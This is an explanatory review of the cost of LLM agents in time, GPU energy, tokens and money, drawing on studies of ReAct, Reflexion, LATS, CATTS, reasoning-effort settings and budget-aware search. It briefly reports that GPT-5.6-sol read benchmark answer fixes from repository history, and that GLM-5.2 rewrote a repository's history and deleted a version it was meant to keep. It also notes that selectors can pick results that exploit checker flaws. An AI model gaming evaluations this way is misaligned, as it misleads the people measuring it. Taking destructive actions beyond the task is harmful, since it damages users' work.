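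The experiments ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one Nvidia A100 GPU and the 70-billion-parameter version on eight. Prefix caching was on except in tests of its effect. The experiments also used a version of LATS modified to run its model calls and tool calls in parallel, since the original code ran them one after another.

A chain of thought takes one model call. The methods with tools made 9.2 times as many on average, and LATS made 71 per request. The 9.2 figure may leave out LATS or be a different kind of average, because LATS's 71 calls alone would bring a simple average across the four methods to nearly 18.

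The context grew as expected from the formula above. On HotpotQA, it grew from around 1,000 tokens to three to four times that length as thoughts and Wikipedia text accumulated. LATS was an exception because each of its calls includes only the path to the current state, not the other branches.

Model calls took 69.4% of the total time and tools took 30.2%. The tools' share depended on the task. An action in the researchers' local copy of WebShop took about 20 milliseconds, while a Wikipedia request took 1.2 seconds on average. On HotpotQA and MATH, the GPU was idle for up to 54.5% of the time while it waited for tools. This idle time is hard to avoid within one task because the agent needs the model's output to choose a tool and the tool's result to continue. Even LLMCompiler, which is designed to overlap model calls with tool calls, did so for only 18.2% of its running time.

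A server can use the idle time for other people's requests. When Kim and colleagues ran many ReAct tasks at once instead of one after another, the server completed 25 times as many HotpotQA tasks per second and 6.2 times as many WebShop tasks, but each task took about twice as long.

Prefix caching cut input processing time by 60.1%, but total model call time by only 15.7%, because most of that time goes to generating output. The benefit was much larger on a busy server, which could handle 5.6 times as many ReAct requests per second with caching, but only 1.03 times as many ordinary chatbot requests. Without caching, processing one agent's long input can delay everyone else's answers. Agents with tools also needed three times as much memory per request as a chain of thought, and 5.4 times as much in the worst case. Caching cut memory use by 64.8% for LATS, whose branches share the start of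 their contexts.

### Diminishing returns from longer runs

Kim and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as an agent takes more steps. For Reflexion on HotpotQA, increasing the running time from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Starting from 56 seconds, another 4-point gain took 269.5 more seconds, 31 times the earlier increase. Each setting was tested on only 50 questions, so 4 points is two questions and the exact ratio is uncertain. But accuracy levelled off for every method and task they tested.

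Raising ReAct's step limit had a similar effect. Accuracy and average time soon levelled off, but the slowest 5% of tasks kept getting slower because a few tasks used every step allowed without being solved. A tighter limit would therefore save a lot of computation on those tasks and lose few correct answers.

Adding worked examples to ReAct's prompt could make the agent faster, even though each call had a longer prompt, because good examples reduced the number of steps it needed. Beyond a certain number, extra examples no longer helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

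LATS can also widen its search by trying more actions at each state. Going from 1 to 16 actions raised accuracy by 14.4 points and cut the average time by 196 seconds, because the calls ran in parallel and the search found good answers sooner. This saving requires enough GPU capacity to run the calls at once.

### How long the user waits

On mathematics problems, search can take longer than voting without being more accurate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAACT*, measured the time per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and eight A100 GPUs. The last three methods in the table all use Monte Carlo tree search with 16 rounds, but they get their possible next steps in different ways. RAP has the model write sub-questions, rStar chooses among five hand-written types of step, and DynaAct picks a few suitable steps from a collection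 of about 40,000.

| Method | Seconds per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1.68 | 45.4% |
| Vote over 16 chains | 26.88 | 52.0% |
| RAP | 64.51 | 51.6% |
| rStar | 54.72 | 54.2% |
| DynaAct | 57.60 | 61.0% |

The tree searches took 33 to 38 times as long as a single chain. RAP took more than twice as long as a vote among 16 chains and was no more accurate. The vote took exactly 16 times as long as one chain, so apparently either the chains ran one after another or the researchers calculated the figure instead of measuring it. If the chains ran in parallel, the vote could be nearly as fast as a single chain. A tree search can't gain as much from parallel calls, because each round depends on the results of the previous one.

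For an agent, the total time over N steps also includes the tools:

total time = Σᵢ (model time in step i + tool time in step i)

The best model for a task can depend on how fast the agent's tools are. Suppose a small model takes 2 seconds per step, a large one takes 8, and the agent has ten minutes. With instant tools, the small model gets 300 steps and the large one 75. If each step also includes a 50-second tool call, they get 11 and 10, so the small model's speed gains it only one extra step.

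Ma, Li and colleagues (*Timely Machine*, 2026) found this pattern in four text adventure games. They gave Qwen3 models of different sizes the same time limits and added delays of 0, 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action. In one game with no added delay, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models when the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds. With 50-second delays, the 32-billion-parameter model did best in all four games. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than larger ones at every delay, so their speed didn't make up for their lower ability.

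Built-in reasoning slows some models much more than others. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested agents that look up financial figures. A higher reasoning setting raised the median wait from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds for GPT-5.2, but only from 21.2 to 25.5 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Is the figure of 348 watt-hours per question right?

Kim and colleagues report that Reflexion used 348 watt-hours of electricity to answer one HotpotQA question with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They compared the most accurate setting of each method with a chatbot that answers a message in one call.

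| Model | Method | Accuracy | Seconds | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Chatbot, one call | Not applicable | 4 | 0.32 Wh |
| 8 billion | Reflexion | 38% | 649 | 41.53 Wh |
| 8 billion | LATS | 80% | 381 | 22.76 Wh |
| 70 billion | Chatbot, one call | Not applicable | 6 | 2.55 Wh |
| 70 billion | Reflexion | 67% | 720 | 348.41 Wh |
| 70 billion | LATS | 82% | 306 | 158.48 Wh |

Reflexion used 137 times as much energy as the chatbot mainly because it kept the same eight GPUs busy for 113 times as long. It used 348 Wh in 720 seconds, an average of about 1,740 watts, or 218 watts per GPU, compared with about 180 watts per GPU for the chatbot.

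But this isn't typical of Reflexion's energy use. The GPUs processed one question at a time, whereas a commercial server processes many requests at once, which greatly reduces the energy for each. The chatbot answered ordinary messages from another dataset, so the ratio doesn't compare two ways of answering the same question. The setting was chosen for accuracy alone, at a point where more computation brought little benefit. The accuracy figures probably depend on oracle feedback, because Kim and colleagues mostly used the original code, which checks HotpotQA answers against the answer key.

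Kim and colleagues calculate that 71.4 million such queries a day would need about 1 gigawatt of power if every query used the most energy-intensive combination in the table and none shared GPUs. They consider the estimate conservative because it leaves out cooling and other hardware, and commercial models can be much larger. In the same table, LATS with the small model was more accurate than Reflexion with the large one and used one-fifteenth of the energy.

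Failed attempts also use energy, so a fairer measure is

energy per completed task = energy of all attempts / number of tasks completed

*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes energy per completed task from energy per token, because a setting that reduces energy per token can still increase energy per completed task if the agent writes more or fails more often. Reflexion with the large model used about 520 Wh per correct answer, and LATS with the small model used 28 Wh.

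### Energy for reading, writing and running tools

Measuring only the GPU misses much of the energy an agent uses. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a coding agent on a machine with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. GPU power rose to about 800 watts while the model was writing and fell to about 150 watts while the CPU ran commands and tests. Components other than the GPUs used about 44% of the total energy.

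Within the GPU, reading and writing use energy differently. The model reads all the new input in parallel, but has to write one token at a time and load its weights from memory for each. A server that handles several requests together can load the weights once for all of them. Fortuna and colleagues describe the energy of one call as

E = c_read × input tokens + (a / b + c₀) × output tokens

where b is the number of requests the server handles together. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on an A100, they measured c_read at 0.02 to 0.03 joules, a at 3.2 joules and c₀ at 0.02 joules. (One watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

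Applied to the 20-step agent from earlier, with 100 output tokens per step and c_read = 0.025, the formula gives:

| Requests handled together | Writing | Reading, no caching | Reading, ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,240 J | 3,375 J | 288 J |
| 256 | 65 J | 3,375 J | 288 J |

On a busy server, reprocessing the history without caching would use about 50 times as much energy as generating new tokens, so caching matters most there. This estimate is rough because it ignores the extra energy needed to generate each token when the context is long.

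Fortuna and colleagues compared agents that carried their full history through six rounds with agents that carried none. Carrying the history raised energy use from 67 to 89 joules for Qwen 2.5 and from 152 to 185 joules for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also calculated that sending 2,700 tokens between agents on different machines over a 5G network takes about 1/500 of the energy the receiving model uses to read them.

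Using several agents for one task adds more of this reading and writing. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks, using six open models. On average, the teams used 6.4 times as much energy and took 6.1 times as long. Energy and time were very closely related in these tests, but time is a poorer guide to energy use when an agent waits a long time for slow tools, because the GPU draws much less power during the wait.

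*TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, gives reference values for everyday use:

| Use | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 Wh |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 Wh | 41 to 1,200 Wh |

By these figures, a coding session uses about as much energy as 940 short chat answers, though it may also do far more work. The short-answer figure is based on seven estimates, the coding-session figure on two, and the agent-task figure on only one.

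## When does extra computation pay off for an agent?

A developer who can afford more computation per task can spend it on an agent in five ways.

| Option | What the agent gains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Think longer before each action | More reasoning about what it already knows | The relevant facts in the context |
| Take more steps | New observations | Actions that do no harm |
| Sample several actions at each step | A choice of next action | A way to choose one |
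| Run several attempts | A choice of finished results | A vote or a checker, and often a reset |
| Search | A chance to leave a bad path early | Scores for unfinished work, and a way back |

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an agent with a single attempt must notice its own early mistakes, because it has no alternative to fall back on. When an agent makes many attempts, the program that picks the winner may select a result that exploits a flaw in the checker.

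### What a fair comparison holds equal

A tree search that uses ten times as much computation as one attempt may succeed more often, but ten separate attempts might do even better. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same total computation. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) finds that published comparisons often don't count everything a method requires, such as training a checker, or use information that a deployed system wouldn't have. Many also count a question as solved if any of the attempts was correct, although the user receives only one answer.

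If each attempt has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that the returned answer is correct is

A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × r

Here n is the number of attempts, and r is the chance that the selector picks a correct answer when there is one. In a hypothetical example from Emadi, p is 20% and each attempt uses one unit of a 12-unit budget.

| | Cheap selector | Better selector |
|---|---|---|
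| Cost of judging one attempt | 0.1 units | 0.8 units |
| Attempts within the budget | 10 | 6 |
| At least one attempt is correct | 89.3% | 73.8% |
| Selector then picks a correct one | 65% | 95% |
| Returned answer is correct | 58.0% | 70.1% |

With the cheap selector, the agent can afford four more attempts but still does worse. Its accuracy with this selector could not exceed 65%, however many attempts it made.

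Some agents instead check each attempt as it finishes and stop at the first one that passes. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 18% of attempts are correct and pass, and 4% are wrong and pass, so about 82% of accepted answers are correct, whatever the limit on attempts. Raising the limit leaves fewer tasks unanswered but produces more wrong answers. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, each extra attempt does net harm on average (0.18 − 5 × 0.04 = −0.02), even before counting the computation it uses.

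### What higher reasoning effort costs

The simplest way to use more computation is to raise the model's reasoning effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each model, they changed only the effort setting.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna rose from 49.4% at low effort to 70.8% at the highest setting tested, but Kimi K3 fell from 77.5% to 73.0%. All eight models also failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved.

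Many of these losses may be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time at both settings has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of succeeding at low effort and then failing at high effort. Sun and colleagues also analysed published results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up in effort, but at about the rate expected by chance. So higher effort doesn't guarantee success on a task that an agent can solve at low effort, but the results don't show that it makes particular tasks harder.

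The evidence on cost is clearer. These are the averages for GPT-5.6-sol on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every setting:

| | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 |
| Charge for input tokens | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 |

The extra 97 cents did not change the outcome. Nearly half of it was spent on input, because the agent has to process a longer history again and again in a longer run. Across all the models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that every setting solved.

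Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. Turning reasoning off eliminated reasoning tokens, but input charges were $0.0258, compared with $0.0021 at low effort.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from finding the answer in the files. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tasks again:

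| Version of the tasks | Low effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Without access to the fix | 59.1% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Without the fix, GPT-5.6-sol solved the same number of tasks at low and extra-high effort, though with only 44 tasks, a real difference of several points could still exist. Some other models solved more tasks at higher effort, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rose from 54.5% to 72.7%.

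At higher effort, agents also checked their own work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, it took 6.6 checking steps per task at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. But an agent's checks may differ from what the task requires. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, its lower-effort run passed, but at maximum effort it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a version it was supposed to keep.

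### Starting low and escalating

Since most of the waste is on easy tasks, an agent could save money by choosing the effort for each task. Sun and colleagues had models choose a setting from the task description alone, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. They had more success with a simple rule:

1. Run the agent at its lowest reasoning setting.
2. Check the result.
3. If it fails, start again from scratch at the highest setting.

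The table compares this rule with always using the highest setting on Terminal-Bench. The costs include both runs when the agent needed two.

| Model | Always highest | Start low, then highest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The rule raised the cost for four other models, by as much as 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the science questions, it saved money for every model, with a median saving of 41.5%.

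The success rates are higher because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if either the low or the high run had solved it, which can't give a lower rate than the high runs alone. They calculated these rates from earlier runs and didn't run the rule itself. Step 2 used the benchmark's own check, which is oracle feedback. A deployed agent would need tests or another reliable check, and a model's opinion of its own work is often a poor substitute.

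Waiting time can matter more than the bill. Sun and colleagues estimated it as

full cost = model charges + hourly wage × output tokens / (3,600 × tokens per second)

If the person's waiting time is valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, the $1.24 run at extra-high effort costs $4.62. This estimate assumes the person does nothing else while the agent writes, and it leaves out the time that tools take.

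### More thought or more action?

Longer reasoning can't reveal a fact on a page the agent hasn't opened. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a web agent to use more tokens on 62 WebArena tasks. The agent, which used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, succeeded 14.8% of the time when it only acted and 23.8% when it wrote a thought before each action. The comparison used the version that wrote thoughts as its starting point.

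- **More steps.** When the agent declares the task finished, the harness prompts it to reconsider, and it may continue acting.
- **More thought.** After each thought, the harness prompts the agent to wait and think again before it acts.
- **More samples.** The agent proposes three, five or seven actions at each step and takes the most common one.

Giving the agent more steps raised its success rate to at least 28%. Having the harness question a finished task, or making the agent think again before an action, raised the rate by less than three percentage points for a similar number of tokens. The agent changed its decision about 25% of the time when the harness questioned a finished task and 15% of the time when it had to think again before an action. Most of the changes after thinking again only reordered the work.

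In one task, an agent that had to change an address saw the right address on the page and declared that it had finished. When prompted to reconsider, it realised that the page only displayed the address, and it clicked the edit button. It needed no new observation to correct the mistake, so extra steps can help even when they don't provide new information from the environment.

The methods' results differed by about three tasks, and more prompting didn't always help. When questioned repeatedly, the agent replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, and the methods' gains didn't add up when they were combined. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the agent with reinforcement learning, starting with a low limit on steps and gradually raising it. This improved its success rate by 9 points on WebVoyager, another web benchmark, and by 8 on WebArena. The trained agent explored more on complex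 tasks and took direct routes on simple ones.

Agents may also think when they should act. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored 4,018 trajectories for this tendency. Reasoning models scored almost three times as high as other models, and agents with higher scores resolved fewer software problems. This correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since hard problems may cause both long reasoning and failure.

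The score can still help to choose between attempts, and this requires no answer key. Making two low-effort attempts at each problem and keeping the one with the lower score resolved 27.3% of the problems. This nearly matched the high-effort result and cost 43% less, at $800 for the whole set.

*Learning When to Plan* turns the choice into a rule, which is to plan only if

expected improvement > cost of planning + harm from changing plans too often

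The last term matters because an agent that keeps replacing its plan may never carry one out. An agent can't calculate these quantities directly. After reinforcement learning, however, the agents carried out their plans, replaced them only when necessary, and did better than agents that never planned.

### Spending more only when the samples disagree

Many of a web agent's steps are obvious, such as clicking Submit on a finished form. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) first measured the effect of sampling the same number of actions at every step and choosing one by vote.

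| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite, success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web, success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the agent stopped improving at ten samples. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, more samples made the agent worse. The researchers suspect that different wordings of the same action split the vote, even though another model grouped equivalent actions beforehand.

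They then tried an arbiter, an extra model call that reads the page and the proposed actions and picks one. It helped when the samples disagreed but sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the samples agreed on. The agent completed 35.0% of the tasks in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority at least once, compared with 46.9% of the rest. Longer tasks offer more chances for an override and are probably harder, which may explain part of this gap.

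Their method, CATTS, therefore calls the arbiter only for disputed steps:

1. Sample several actions and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Calculate each group's share of the votes, p(a).
3. Measure the disagreement U.
4. If U is at or below a threshold, take the most common action. Otherwise, call the arbiter.

Two measures of disagreement work:

U = −Σₐ p(a) × log p(a), or U = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

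The first measure is the entropy of the votes. The second is 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most popular actions. If five samples split four to one, the second measure is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4, and if they split three, one and one, it is 1 − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would accept the vote in the first case and call the arbiter in the second.

| Method, with five samples | WebArena-Lite, success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web, success | Tokens per task |
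|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, gap between top two | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

CATTS called the arbiter on about 40% to 60% of steps. On WebArena-Lite it used fewer tokens than voting despite these extra calls, probably because better choices led to shorter runs. On Online-Mind2Web it used slightly more tokens than voting. The table shows results at the best threshold for each version, which overstates the method's performance. Averaged over all the thresholds tested, its success rate on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

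CATTS makes better use of several samples, but generating them still takes many tokens. On WebArena-Lite, an agent that samples one action per step uses about 247,000 tokens per solved task, and the best version of CATTS uses about 846,000. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if the tasks that the single-sample agent fails are valuable enough.

### Counting tokens and tool calls together

Token counts don't include the cost of searches and other tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore add a fixed price for each tool call to the token charges in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* and point out that running attempts in parallel repeats many tool calls, while extending a single attempt tends to produce shallow searches.

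Tool charges can far exceed token charges. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a question with five searches costs 2.5 cents for the searches and less than a tenth of a cent for the tokens, assuming half a cent per search and the token prices of a small open model. With an expensive model and a cheap tool, the tokens could cost more than the tool calls.

Liu and colleagues found that agents often don't use a larger budget when given one. They ran ReAct agents with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, under different limits on searches and page visits. They also tested a budget tracker, which shows the agent after each tool result how many calls it has used and how many remain. The last column shows cost divided by accuracy.

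| Method | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| ReAct with budget tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, because the agents stopped early. The tracker matched the accuracy of the largest budget at 31% lower cost. It improved accuracy in every combination of three models and three benchmarks, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

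### A search that narrows as the budget runs out

A tracker leaves it to the model to decide how to use the remaining budget. Li and colleagues put this decision into the search algorithm. Their Budget-Aware Value Tree works as follows:

1. The program picks a saved state at random, favouring states with higher values. The question itself starts with a value of 0.1 out of 1.
2. If the state's value is at least 0.8, the model writes an answer. If the last action brought no progress, the model tries a different query. Otherwise, it continues with one more step.
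3. The same model, acting as a critic, judges how much the new action helped. The program adds this change to the value of the previous state.
4. After the first answer, the program also averages each state's value with those of the states below it.
5. The search continues until the tool calls or tokens run out, and the program returns the answer with the highest value.

Li and colleagues have the critic rate the change instead of the whole state because models tend to overrate their own work. If the search has found no answer when the budget is nearly gone, the model must answer from the best state so far.

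The chance of picking state i is

P(i) = Vᵢ^(1/r) / Σⱼ Vⱼ^(1/r)

where V is a state's value and r is the share of the budget that remains, counting either tool calls or tokens, whichever is closer to running out. For two states with values of 0.6 and 0.3, the chances are:

| Budget left | Exponent 1/r | Better state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Half | 2 | 80% | 20% |
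| A quarter | 4 | 94% | 6% |

The search therefore explores early and concentrates on its best path later. The table below compares this search with a vote among as many separate attempts as the same budget allows. The scores are average exact matches on four question sets, including HotpotQA.

| Model | Tool calls allowed | Vote | Value tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 19.4% | 33.8% |
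| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 | 26.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 33.4% | Not stated |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 28.9% | 38.6% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the value tree did as well with five calls as the vote did with 20. But the vote counts only completed attempts, and five calls with 2,000 output tokens may not be enough to finish one. The value tree is always forced to give an answer, which may explain some of its lead at the lowest budget.

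Ablation tests show that the tree does not help by itself. With ten calls, choosing states at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for voting. Adding the critic's values raised the score to 30.9%, and the budget rule raised it to 38.8%.

Li and colleagues also prove that, given enough steps, the search reaches a state good enough to answer from. If K is the number of good steps needed and q is the lowest chance of picking the right state at any point, the chance of failure is at most ε after

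M ≥ (K + √(2K × ln(1/ε)) + 2 × ln(1/ε)) / q

steps. The proof assumes that a path exists on which every step makes progress. It guarantees a high rating from the critic, not a correct answer. The number of steps is also far beyond any real budget. With ten saved states, values from 0.1 to 1 and an exponent of up to 5, q is one in a million. For K = 7 and ε = 5%, the formula requires about 19 million steps.

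### Cost per solved task

One way to compare strategies that differ in both price and success rate is to divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of tasks solved.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured the extra computation in tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column of the table gives the extra tokens per extra correct answer, both relative to ReAct.

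| Task | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per correct answer | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 38.3% | 24,000 | |
| HotpotQA | Vote over three runs | 44.4% | 63,000 | 306,000 |
| HotpotQA | Reflexion with the answer key | 46.0% | 101,000 | 486,000 |
| GSM8K | ReAct | 75.7% | 4,900 | |
| GSM8K | One revision of the answer | 85.9% | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| GSM8K | Combining three runs | 87.7% | 15,900 | 85,000 |

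Reflexion used the answer key to decide when to stop, and would do worse without it. On HotpotQA, each extra correct answer took at least 12 times as many tokens as an average ReAct success, because another attempt repeats the searches and rereads the results. On GSM8K, a single extra call to reread and revise the finished attempt added ten points and used 28% more tokens. GPT-4 had already scored above 90% on GSM8K in 2023, so 75.7% looks low for this model, and part of the gain may have come from repairing answers that the ReAct format had spoiled.

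The average cost can hide how expensive the last few successes are. On DeepSWE, Sun and colleagues compared three retry rules, all of which allow a second run only if the first one fails. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol:

| First run, then retry | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | $2.83 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | $4.94 |
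| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | $7.56 |

Each additional task solved costs about $12 when moving from the first rule to the second, and about $70 when moving from the second to the third.

The following comparison uses invented numbers. A low-effort run costs $0.50 and solves 60% of tasks. A high-effort run costs $2.00 and solves 75% of tasks, including half of the tasks that a low-effort run fails. One strategy always uses high effort. The other starts with low effort and switches to high effort if a check rejects the result. The imperfect check in the last column accepts 10% of bad results and rejects 10% of good ones.

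| | Always high | Start low, perfect check | Start low, imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $2.00 | $1.30 | $1.34 |
| Tasks solved | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.67 | $1.63 | $1.73 |

With a perfect check that costs nothing, starting low is cheaper per task whenever

chance that low effort succeeds > cost of a low run / cost of a high run

The threshold here is 25%. If low effort solved only 10% of the tasks, the agent would need both runs for the other 90%, and starting with low effort would cost an average of $2.30 per task.

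The cost of checking results also matters. If a person on the average US wage needed two minutes to check each low-effort result, this would add $1.12 per task. Starting with low effort would then cost $3.02 per solved task, more than always using high effort.

Low effort alone has the lowest cost per solved task, at $0.83, but leaves 40% of the tasks unsolved. Escalating with a free, perfect check solves another 20% of the tasks and raises the average cost per task by $0.80, which is $4.00 for each additional success. Escalating is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth more than $4.00.
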